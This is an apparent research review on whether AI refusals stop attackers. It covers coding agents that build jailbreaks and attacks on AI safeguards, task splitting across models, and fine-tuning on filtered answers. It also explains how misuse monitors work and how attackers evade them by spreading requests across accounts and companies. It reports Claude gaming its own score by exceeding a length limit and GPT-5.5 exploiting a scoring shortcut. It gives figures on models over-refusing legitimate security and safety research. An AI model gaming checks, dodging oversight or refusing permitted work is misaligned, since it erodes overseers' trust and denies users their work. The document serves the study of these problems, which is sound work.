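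*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could do such work without expert guidance. Each agent received a description of a defence and its code, and had to produce altered images that fooled the defence. The collection had 51 defences from published research and 24 from an online course, whose creators had rewritten them to be easy to study.

An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 75% of the course versions but only 13% of the research versions. The agent that did best on the research versions succeeded on 21% of them and 54% of the course versions. People sometimes wrongly attribute both the 75% and the 21% to one agent.

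The low scores on real defences probably reflect a lack of ability more than refusals, and while assistants were this weak, it hardly mattered whether they refused. Research code is often messy and badly documented, and Carlini and colleagues could not get most of their 211 candidate defences to run after a few hours' work. Showing the agents a published attack on the same defence didn't help much.

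### Agents that improve attack methods

By 2026, agents had become much better at building on other people's work. *Claudini* gave each agent more than 30 earlier attack methods, their results, and software that scored new versions within a fixed computing budget. The agent then repeatedly changed a method, tested it and used the result to decide what to try next.

One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reads a written policy and judges whether a message breaks it. An attack succeeded if the model judged a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to be safe. Claude Opus 4.6 developed attack methods in two separate runs. On 40 questions it had not seen during development, these methods succeeded 75% and 80% of the time, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Getting past this safeguard does not guarantee an answer, because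 the model behind it may also refuse.

The other main target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Here, an attack succeeded if the model printed a particular harmless word instead of doing what the user had asked. The agents' best methods worked in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

Refusals by coding agents could have lowered these success rates at most from 80% to 48% against the safeguard and from 100% to 82% against Meta-SecAlign, because an attacker could still have used the earlier methods, which are public. Even that reduction would have required every capable agent to refuse, including those that anyone can download.

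### What a refusal by Claude would have cost

*Claudini* also compared four agents on the exercise with random tokens. The score is a *loss*, which measures how unlikely the model is to produce the output the attacker wants, so a lower loss means a better attack. Each extra point means the wanted output is at least 2.7 times less likely. The table gives the loss on tests that the agents had not seen.

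| Source of the attack method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| A strong earlier method, tuned automatically | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 3.64 |
| The same earlier method, untuned | 4.02 |

The difference between Kimi and Claude was much smaller than the variation between individual tests, so the two were about equally good. Both models' methods succeeded 100% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B. Against a smaller version of that model, Kimi's method succeeded 92% of the time and Claude's 84%. If Claude had refused to take part, an attacker who switched to Kimi would have done practically as well.

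Not every open-weight model would have been good enough. GLM-5.1 did worse than the earlier public method with automatic tuning, so an attacker with no better agent would have done better with that method. GPT-5.5 also did much worse than Kimi, although its filters didn't affect that result. It found a shortcut that lowered the loss without improving the attack, and the researchers told the model not to use it. A model's general ability therefore seems to be at best a rough guide to how well it does this work. The comparison covers only one kind of task, and Claude might have come out ahead on another.

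### What these attacks need

The programs in *Claudini* need access to the target's parameters, so an attacker can't run them directly against a closed model, whether or not a coding assistant would refuse to write them. Open-weight models don't have this protection, and neither do open-weight safeguards, which a company may place in front of a closed model.

The agents also depended heavily on the library of earlier methods. On the tests used during development, Claude's best loss was 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only one well-known method. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. Most of the agents' progress came from combining and adjusting existing methods, and new ideas were rare. This dependence doesn't hinder attackers much, because the earlier methods are public and the researchers have also released the new ones. It also makes refusals less valuable, since an attacker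 can use a published method without asking an assistant to invent one.

Agents need some supervision too. In one run, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began to game its score, for example by exceeding a fixed limit on attack length. This raised its score without improving its attacks on new questions. An attacker who didn't notice would waste computing time.

Other attack programs don't need the target's parameters. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 improve a program that produces jailbreak prompts and tests them on models through the same kind of access that customers have. An attack counted as successful if at least two of three judge models classified the target's response as harmful. On models that Claude had not used while improving the program, the prompts succeeded 17 percentage points more often than those in the strongest existing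 collection. The whole project took about 15 hours and cost $116.

To find out how much the programming contributed, Gautam and colleagues restricted what the agent could change. The attack success rates are averages for the later rounds against GPT-4.1:

| What the agent could change | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% |
| Settings and written attack strategies | 64% |
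| The whole program | 79% |

Being able to rewrite the program therefore added 15 points more than being able to write new strategies. Claude did this work even though its purpose was much plainer than in *Claudini*, since the agent edited instructions for jailbreak prompts and could read the harmful responses they produced. Gautam and colleagues used the same coding agent in every experiment, so their results don't show how much worse an attacker would do with an open-weight one.

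### The same code serves both sides

Attack code is *dual use*, meaning it helps both people who want to cause harm and people who want to prevent it. Researchers have to attack a defence to find out whether it works. According to Carlini and colleagues, other researchers found more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples ineffective. If assistants refused to write attack code, more such defences would stay in use. *Claudini* argues that every new defence should at least survive attacks by coding agents.

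Anthropic decides what Claude Fable 5 should block partly by asking whether attackers or defenders gain more. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
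| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

The examples in Anthropic's full list concern computers, networks and physical infrastructure, and none is a program that searches for weaknesses in an AI model. By Anthropic's test, most such programs would probably count as dual use, because defenders need them at least as much as attackers do. But it is unclear from the list whether the classifiers would block them.

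Models do sometimes refuse AI research on other grounds. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, mainly because they objected to its purpose, such as reducing a model's autonomy. None of this research involved attack code, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same models would refuse to write it. They do show a weakness of judging requests by their purpose. A model usually knows only the purpose the user gives, so an honest researcher may be refused help that a dishonest one would get.

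*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging requests by their technical content instead. Its criteria are how much a request contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how difficult the work is, how much it helps defenders, and how often legitimate users need it. A developer could use the framework to refuse dangerous requests more consistently. But attackers and researchers often need exactly the same program, and the framework can't be used to distinguish them. For that, the company has to know something about the user.

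### How often filters stop legitimate work

The most detailed count of refused security work comes from a competition in which students defended live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that the students had sent to language models. The models refused 12.2% of them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B refused 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but none about logs. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" and 11.2% of the rest.

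There's no sign that saying the work was authorised made the models more likely to comply, and they had no way to check the claim. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. People may be more likely to mention authorisation when a request is sensitive, which could explain some of the difference. When the researchers removed these statements from refused requests, the refusal rate for the same group of tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall could be chance, since a model sometimes accepts a request it refused before.

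These figures may overstate outright refusals, because Campbell and colleagues also counted answers that gave only vague advice. The models date from 2024, and the filters on newer models work differently. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders still faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion by AI agents. OpenAI (2026) later traced the intrusion to a test of its own models. The investigators wanted to use AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because the record contained real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers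 and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the record from leaving its systems.

Switching models solved the problem for Hugging Face, as it could for an attacker. But Hugging Face had the hardware and staff to run a large model at short notice. It now advises other companies to choose and test such a model before they need it. A small company that hasn't done so may lose more from a refusal than a prepared attacker would.

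### More access for approved users

It is hard to tell from a request who is asking, so developers have begun to check who their users are. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in early 2026. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with its standard filters. Approved defenders get the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, though OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords or attack other people's systems. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI trained mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

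In August, OpenAI expanded access under the name Daybreak. Its Blue tier removes the separate filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, and its Red tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed a set of advanced requests, such as ones to develop a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
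|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the separate filters made almost no difference, because the model's own training led it to refuse nearly everything the filters would have blocked. OpenAI chose especially sensitive requests for this test, so the figures don't show how often ordinary security work is refused. The Blue tier is meant for less sensitive work, where OpenAI acknowledges that the separate filters also block legitimate requests.

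Anthropic has been more restrictive. In April, it was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that its next release was one underlying model in two versions. A small group of approved organisations gets Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters. Everyone else gets Fable 5, and their flagged requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, but Anthropic tells users to expect it often in cybersecurity work.

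That arrangement may do little against attack programs aimed at AI models. *Claudini* and *AutoRISE* both used Claude Opus 4.6 to improve their attacks, and that model is older than Opus 4.8, which takes over from Fable 5. An attacker whose request went to Opus 4.8 might therefore still get a capable assistant, unless Opus 4.8 also refused.

Access programmes also make approved accounts more attractive to steal, because someone who took over a Red account could use a model that completes 95% of very sensitive requests. OpenAI verifies users' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to make legal declarations about their work. Since September, individual Daybreak users have also had to protect their accounts with physical security keys.

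The programmes were designed for people who protect ordinary software. OpenAI's list of work for them includes code review, malware analysis and penetration testing, but not attacks on AI models, so a researcher who tests language models can't be sure of qualifying. How much exclusion hinders an attacker depends on how much better the restricted models are at writing attack programs than the models anyone can download. In *Claudini*, the best closed model had no advantage over Kimi K2.6, but the experiment didn't include Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6-Cyber.

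## Can a filter that works as intended still help an attacker?

A model that refuses every harmful request can still help an attacker, because its filter has to let harmless answers through. The attacker can combine those answers into something harmful, or use them to train an unfiltered model. A company can catch some of this by examining many requests together, but it has little chance of catching an attacker who spreads the requests across several companies' models.

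Researchers have mostly studied this problem in areas such as hacking and weapons. It probably also applies to attacks on AI models, since a generator that refuses to write a jailbreak may still do the harmless parts of the work.

### Splitting a task between two models

Jones and colleagues write the choice that their attacker makes in each round as a function

*a*(*M*, *τ*, *r*) = (*x*ₙ, *m*ₙ).

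Here *M* is the set of available models, *τ* is the transcript of all earlier prompts and outputs, with the model used for each, and *r* is a test the winning output must pass. The function gives the next prompt, *x*ₙ, and the model that receives it, *m*ₙ.

The output that achieves the attacker's goal can come from any model in the set, and all the outputs before it can be harmless. If the set contains only one model, the definition reduces to the usual kind of safety test, so a company that tests only its own model has covered only the single-model case.

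In the experiments, a strong model did the harmless part of each task and a weak model did the harmful part. To check that the gain came from combining models, the researchers also had each model try the whole task alone, both in one step and in parts. The table shows the better of the two results for each model.

| Task | Weak model alone | Strong model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with a deliberate security hole | 3% (Llama 2 70B) | 0% (Claude 3 Opus) | 43% |
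| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2% (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | 0% (DALL-E 3) | 30% |
| Hacking scripts | 11% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 2% (Claude 3 Opus) | 22% |

Each figure is the share of tasks where the output was both harmful in the intended way and good enough to use. There were 300 code tasks, 100 image tasks and 130 hacking tasks.

Other pairs gained less. Mixtral completed 25% of the code tasks alone and 31% with Claude 3 Opus, while the smaller Llama 2 13B completed at most 4% with any partner. The weak model has to be good enough to do the harmful part, but if it can already do the whole task, a stronger model adds little. As open-weight models improve, attackers will need stronger models for fewer tasks.

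One limit of the study is that it used GPT-4 to judge the code and the scripts, and Claude 3 Opus to write the tasks. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing how each one was made, so the image result doesn't depend on an AI judge. Another limit is that they didn't try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, so a determined attacker might have succeeded more than 0% of the time.

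Later work found large gains with newer models. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models usually refuse and weak open-weight models usually get wrong. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best of four jailbreak methods raised this to 18.7%, and task splitting raised it to 50.6%. The attacker's real gain was smaller than the rise from 1.3% to 50.6%, because the weak model could already get some questions right by guessing. Splitting had no advantage over jailbreaks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered 64.7% of the questions correctly when asked directly.

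GPT-5's safeguards still had some effect, since it answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions. In the earlier formula for how much a filter hinders an attacker, (1 − *p*)(*f* − *u*), the acceptance rate *p* had risen from about 1% to about 48%. If every smaller question looked innocent, *p* would be close to 1 and the filter would hardly hinder the attacker.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with AI agents. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone. When it directed GPT-5.2 agents that were each given only a small part of the task, together they solved between 37% and 40%.

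### Training an open model on harmless answers

Task splitting requires the strong model's help with every new task. An attacker can avoid this by using the strong model's answers to train an open-weight model, which then works without further help.

Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, collected harmless scientific answers from guarded models and trained unfiltered models on them. They then tested the trained models on eight tasks about chemical weapons. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

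PGR = (*m*(*F*) − *m*(*W*)) / (*m*(*S*) − *m*(*W*)).

Here *m* is a model's score, *W* is the open model before training, *F* is the same model after training, and *S* is the strong model with its safeguards bypassed. If the open model scored 1 before training and 2 afterwards, and the strong model scored 3, the PGR would be 50%.

Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap when trained on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strong model. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open model's own answers gave little improvement or made the model worse. The gain therefore came from something in the strong model's answers that the other sources lacked.

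To estimate how much the safeguards helped, the researchers trained Llama on two other sets of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The set with harmful answers gave a PGR of 50.9%, and the harmless set gave 33.7%. Keeping harmful answers out of the training data reduced the gain by about a third ((50.9 − 33.7) / 50.9).

But using a newer model more than made up for this. The PGR was 71.1% when the harmless answers came from Claude Opus 4, compared with 38.8% for those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both figures measure progress towards the older model's level, so Llama did not get 71% of the way to Claude Opus 4. Attackers get better training material from each more capable guarded model, even if its filter works perfectly.

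These percentages are rough. A language model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers. Chemical weapons experts agreed with the model's preferences 88% of the time, but when the researchers put mistakes into good answers, the score fell for only about half of the mistakes. A serious mistake can make a procedure useless. The scores also don't measure whether anybody could carry out the written instructions.

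A much stricter filter blocked a great deal of legitimate chemistry without reducing what the open model learned. The researchers tried a demonstration system protected by Constitutional Classifiers, which refused 99.92% of their original harmless requests. They still collected enough other harmless answers from it to train Llama, which recovered 49.0% of the gap. Training on comparable answers from a model without the classifiers recovered 47.2%.

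A narrower restriction might work better, because the gain depended on how close the training material was to the harmful subject. Training on answers about biology gave a PGR of only 17%. A company could limit access to just the few fields closest to the harmful subject, but students and ordinary manufacturers need those fields too.

### What checking single answers can't rule out

Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his own Three Laws of Robotics: several robots could each do something that looked innocent and together poison a person. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, mention his example in a general argument about filters. They write a harmful text *w* as

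*w* = *S*(*e*₁, *e*₂, …, *e*ₙ),

where each *e* is a harmless piece and *S* is the way to put the pieces together. If the attacker requests each piece in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one answer at a time never has the other pieces or *S*. It can stop the attack only by blocking pieces that other people legitimately need. In the extreme case the pieces are letters of the alphabet, and a model that couldn't write letters would be useless.

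The argument applies only if the attacker knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. In the example of the letters, somebody who can assemble the text from single letters must already know it. The argument therefore proves that checking single answers can't guarantee safety, but not that attackers will often benefit. The experiments on task splitting suggest that they sometimes will, since a weak model could often plan the split and combine the answers.

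*LLM Censorship* also points out that if a model can put its answer into any code the user specifies, a filter that reads only the answer can't detect whether a harmless-looking text stands for a forbidden one. In theory, such a filter has to allow everything or block everything. This result assumes the model follows coding instructions without mistakes, and it doesn't cover filters that also read the user's request.

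A later paper measures how much an attacker learns from a whole series of answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start with the attacker's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question. If it rises from *p* to *q*, the leak is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*).

If the attacker's confidence in the answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leak is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leak is only about 0.02, which makes sense because the attacker still hardly knows the answer.

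In a small experiment on biology questions, task splitting had an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for the jailbreak method PAIR. It also set off the filter less than a third as often. With the same attacking model, the difference between the two methods on chemistry questions was small enough to be due to chance.

If a filter keeps the leak from any single answer below *ε*, the leak from *k* answers is at most *kε* plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero and the company wants a total leak of at most 1 across 100 answers, *ε* can be at most 0.01.

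A model can achieve this by leaving questions unanswered at random. If a single answer could leak as much as 0.5, the model may answer only 0.01 / 0.5, or 2%, of such questions. Harmless users who ask them would get an answer just as rarely. Glukhov and colleagues prove more generally that limiting leaks reduces usefulness, especially when honest users want the same knowledge as attackers. The loss of usefulness is large because the filter has to treat every user as a possible attacker. A company that checks each user's earlier questions may be able to avoid some of this loss.

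### Monitoring a user over many requests

Brown and colleagues (2025) first tested filters that check each request separately. They measured each filter's *AUC*, the chance that it gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A standard filter, Llama Guard 3, had an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of these attacks raised the AUCs to 0.89 and 0.76.

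The researchers then built a monitor that stores each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together. The AUC for split tasks rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller, specially trained filter. All the monitors raised many more false alarms when attackers' accounts also contained a lot of harmless requests. The researchers assumed that each attacker kept the same account.

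*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups, including some that read a whole conversation with an AI agent. Most caught between 78% and 96% of split tasks while flagging up to 10% of harmless conversations. A 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for a large service. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack and the monitor caught 90% of attacks, it would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

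The monitors also often gave warnings at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues counted a warning as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack. Depending on the set-up, the monitors gave well-timed warnings on only 14% to 50% of the split tasks. Nearly all the badly timed warnings came too early, often at a preparatory step that caused no harm. An early warning is better than none for stopping an attack, but it gives the company less reason to block a customer.

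Many of the monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent had already refused. For most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which it refused at the first harmful step. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. A company might still want to know who made the request, but blocking the conversation would add no protection.

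The attacks a monitor catches also depend on what it judges. A monitor that judged the purpose of the messages had an AUC of 0.96 on split tasks but only 0.52 on prompt injection, hardly better than guessing. A version that judged the agent's actions scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.985 on prompt injection. These results come from artificial conversations, nearly all written by one model, so the figures could differ for real users.

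### Linking accounts at one company

An attacker can open several accounts to evade a monitor that tracks each user separately. Brown and colleagues (2026) therefore built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts. It first scores each request separately. When a group contains enough suspicious requests, a language model reviews them together to determine whether they belong to one attack. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

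*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, which works without any information about users. One model places requests that could serve the same harmful plan close together, and a second checks whether their subjects are similar. A new request that matches earlier ones on both counts can receive the same decision.

| Monitor | Harmful tasks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
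| Brown and colleagues, 10 harmless conversations per attack conversation | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| The same monitor, 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation | 66% | 1.5% |
| TwinGate | Over 76% | Under 0.2% |

An attack counted as caught if the first monitor blocked any of its harmful requests, even a late one. With 100 harmless conversations for each attack conversation, an ordinary monitor caught 55% of attacks at the same false alarm rate, so linking accounts added about 11 percentage points. Real services probably have far more harmless conversations per attack conversation, and linking accounts helps less as that ratio rises.

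TwinGate looks much better on false alarms, but it failed a stricter test in August 2026. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences, including TwinGate, on 91 programming tasks that models refuse, split into 365 parts, and on 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of programming. The test allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests. On kinds of task that the defences had not been developed on, attacks succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

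Both results can be right. TwinGate's own test drew its harmless requests from general collections, while the harmless requests in the later test were for exactly what the attacker needed. The later test is harder and probably closer to the situation that matters most, in which a legitimate programmer and an attacker want the same piece of code.

Sun, Zhao and their co-authors also prove that better analysis of the requests can't solve this problem. Three accounts that each ask for a different piece could belong to three strangers or to one attacker who combines the answers offline. The company's records are identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies on them must either block the strangers or let the attacker through.

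They calculate how many harmless requests even an ideal defender would have to block. They assume that each of the 365 requests that make up the 91 attacks has one harmless twin, which the defender can't tell apart from it. To stop every attack, the defender has to block at least one request from each, along with its twin, so it blocks at least 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 25%. If it is willing to block only 1% of harmless requests, it can stop each attack only about 4% of the time.

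### Identity checks and limits on bulk use

The proof applies when harmless users are as hard to recognise as attackers. If honest customers return with long-standing accounts and attackers have to use new ones, the company can treat new accounts more strictly. The paper's suggested remedies include reliable ways to link a person's accounts and a cost for opening new ones.

Kaunismaa and colleagues similarly suggest that companies could check customers' identities, as banks do, or reserve advanced scientific help for approved users. OpenAI already has such a programme for cybersecurity. Identity checks make it harder to spread requests over many accounts, though they don't reveal what a customer will do with a harmless answer. They also take away privacy and can exclude people who have good reasons to use a model but can't easily prove who they are.

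Companies could also limit how many answers one customer can collect, but how well this would work against training depends on the task. In one experiment with up to 10,000 examples, Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the trained model kept improving on some tasks but stopped improving after 500 examples on others. To prevent the training from helping on those other tasks, a limit would have to be below 500 answers in the relevant field, and a chemistry student might need that many in a year.

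Such limits work only with identity checks, because an attacker who wants 5,000 answers could collect 100 from each of 50 accounts. Even a strict limit would do little against task splitting, because the attacks on GPT-5 and the other models in the 2025 study sent the strong model at most 12 requests per question.

### When the parts go to different companies

Each of these monitors relies on one company's records. In the code experiment by Jones and colleagues, an attacker could run the weak model on their own computer, where no company could monitor the harmful part. The company running the strong model would receive only an ordinary request for working code. A monitor might still detect traces of the harmful aim across a series of such requests, but the attacker can also split the series among several companies. Suppose a monitor examines a group of requests only once it contains six suspicious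 ones. An attacker who sent 12 suspicious requests to one company would trigger an examination, but one who sent four to each of three companies with identical monitors would not.

Identity checks alone wouldn't solve this. Each company could know the customer's real name and still have a record of only four harmless requests, unless the companies shared what they knew.

If the target is an AI model, the company that runs it can still check the finished attack, as with images. In two months of testing by six people, Brown and colleagues found that their monitor, which they had designed for split tasks, also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. The testers reused variants of the same jailbreak in different sessions and accounts, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as the variants accumulated.

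## What do real attackers do when a tool refuses?

Attackers in threat reports usually found a way around refusals. Some asked the same tool for harmless-looking parts of the work, and others used another company's model, ran an open-weight one or bought stolen access. But the reports seldom describe what a particular attacker did after a refusal, and almost all of the attacks targeted people or ordinary computers, not AI models.

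### A campaign that went ahead anyway

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the clearest case. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia. The plan involved fake social media accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents, and ChatGPT refused to help with it.

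At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered most of the topics in the original plan and listed hashtags the campaign had launched. OpenAI's investigators found one of these hashtags on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, in posts that began in late October. The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most.

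It's unclear what replaced ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reported that the campaign probably used Chinese models running on local computers, but OpenAI's own report did not identify the tool used against Takaichi. The user claimed that teams in their province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also mentioned 300 operators in that province, so people may have written the plan themselves.

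The campaign reached almost nobody, apparently for reasons mostly unrelated to the refusal. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most popular image on Pixiv had 108. The user said social media companies took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. ChatGPT might have improved the plan, but OpenAI found across its cases that the popularity of the accounts posting the material mattered more than whether AI had written it.

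### Staying with the same tool

Other attackers kept using the tool that had refused them but made more limited requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer instead got pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. This resembles the task splitting that researchers have tested, except that a skilled person, rather than a weaker model, did the harmful part. OpenAI found no evidence that the developer gained any ability that public sources couldn't have provided. Someone with less skill might not have known which pieces to ask for.

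A Chinese hacking group did much the same with Google's Gemini. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), the group used Gemini several days a week to fix code and do research. Gemini did not comply when the group tried to create things that broke Google's rules, but the group evidently still found it useful. Google later disabled the group's accounts.

Sometimes attackers can run an entire operation with the content a tool agrees to write. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run by a Chinese company working for provincial governments, that asked ChatGPT to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. ChatGPT refused, but it did write comments, supposedly by ordinary Americans, that blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. Many Americans sincerely hold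 that view, so a filter that blocked it would also block normal political speech.

Some banned attackers also try to return. OpenAI says large scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with slightly different behaviour. A Russian influence operation called Stop News, which OpenAI exposed in October 2024, was using ChatGPT again in 2025. If an equally good unfiltered model had been just as convenient, these groups would have had little reason to come back.

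There is much less evidence of attackers giving up. The closest comes from criminal forums that the security company Check Point monitors. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) reports that people looking for Claude jailbreaks were told that easy public ones no longer existed, and that developing new ones was expensive because the accounts were eventually closed. Some of those people may have given up, but nobody knows how many.

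### Several tools for one job

Attackers also combine tools. When Stop News returned, it used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos. In the most elaborate cases, it also used ChatGPT to describe each scene for what appeared to be another company's video generator, which OpenAI couldn't identify. A separate group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to research how DeepSeek could automate more of the work. OpenAI doesn't know whether the group went ahead.

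In July 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks on at least 14 companies. The evidence came from the hacker's working files, which the security firm OALABS obtained. Files like these can show how an attacker used every tool, whereas an AI company normally has records only for its own tools.

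None of these cases shows that a refusal made anyone switch. The Russian operators may have needed a video generator for something ChatGPT didn't do, and the phishing group may have considered DeepSeek because it was cheap. Using several AI tools is also normal, and Check Point found that the companies whose networks it analysed used ten on average.

The habit of using several models still matters, because people who already use three can replace one within minutes. They have accounts, know roughly what each model does well and don't need to learn anything new, so a refusal that might slow other attackers barely delays them.

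### Open models and stolen access

The most recent official evidence comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks on computer networks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's explanation that attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers." These frameworks are programs that let an AI model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. Security professionals originally built them to test defences.

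An *API* lets other software use a model. Customers identify themselves with a secret key, and the company bills the key's owner. Someone who steals a key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell access to others. Google describes a thriving black market in these keys, many of them stolen from badly secured open-source AI tools.

Attackers who use an open-weight model can escape every kind of filter, but those who use a resold key still face the model's trained refusals and any classifiers, and they lose access when the company or the owner cancels the key. A resold key mainly helps them escape the account rules, because the record of suspicious activity belongs to someone else and they can replace a key that stops working.

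The NCSC did not say how many attackers used each source, or whether they had tried ordinary accounts first. It found that the attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, and that these attackers' activity was easy to detect. The tools' advantages were speed, persistence and cost.

### Why pay for a model that refuses?

Some people buy stolen access to a filtered model, even though unfiltered ones are free to download, because they don't know what they are getting. The sellers of an underground service called Xanthorox advertised it as a private, custom-built AI for writing malware and phishing messages. Google's investigators found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, and they disabled the accounts and projects behind it.

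Quality is probably the main reason for buyers who do know. Check Point found that forum members wanted to run their own models to avoid moderation, bans and loss of privacy, but were disappointed when they tried. Members estimated that it would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months of training, and they complained that the models made things up. A seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive." RAPTOR's developers, who make a legitimate security research tool, also found locally run models unreliable at writing attack code, while commercial models wrote code that compiled, at a cost of about $0.03 per software flaw.

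The earlier formula helps to show what a buyer must expect. Someone who has only an unfiltered model succeeds with probability *u*. If they add a better, filtered model that accepts a share *p* of their requests and succeeds with probability *f* when it does, and use the unfiltered model after each refusal, their success rate rises by

*p*(*f* − *u*).

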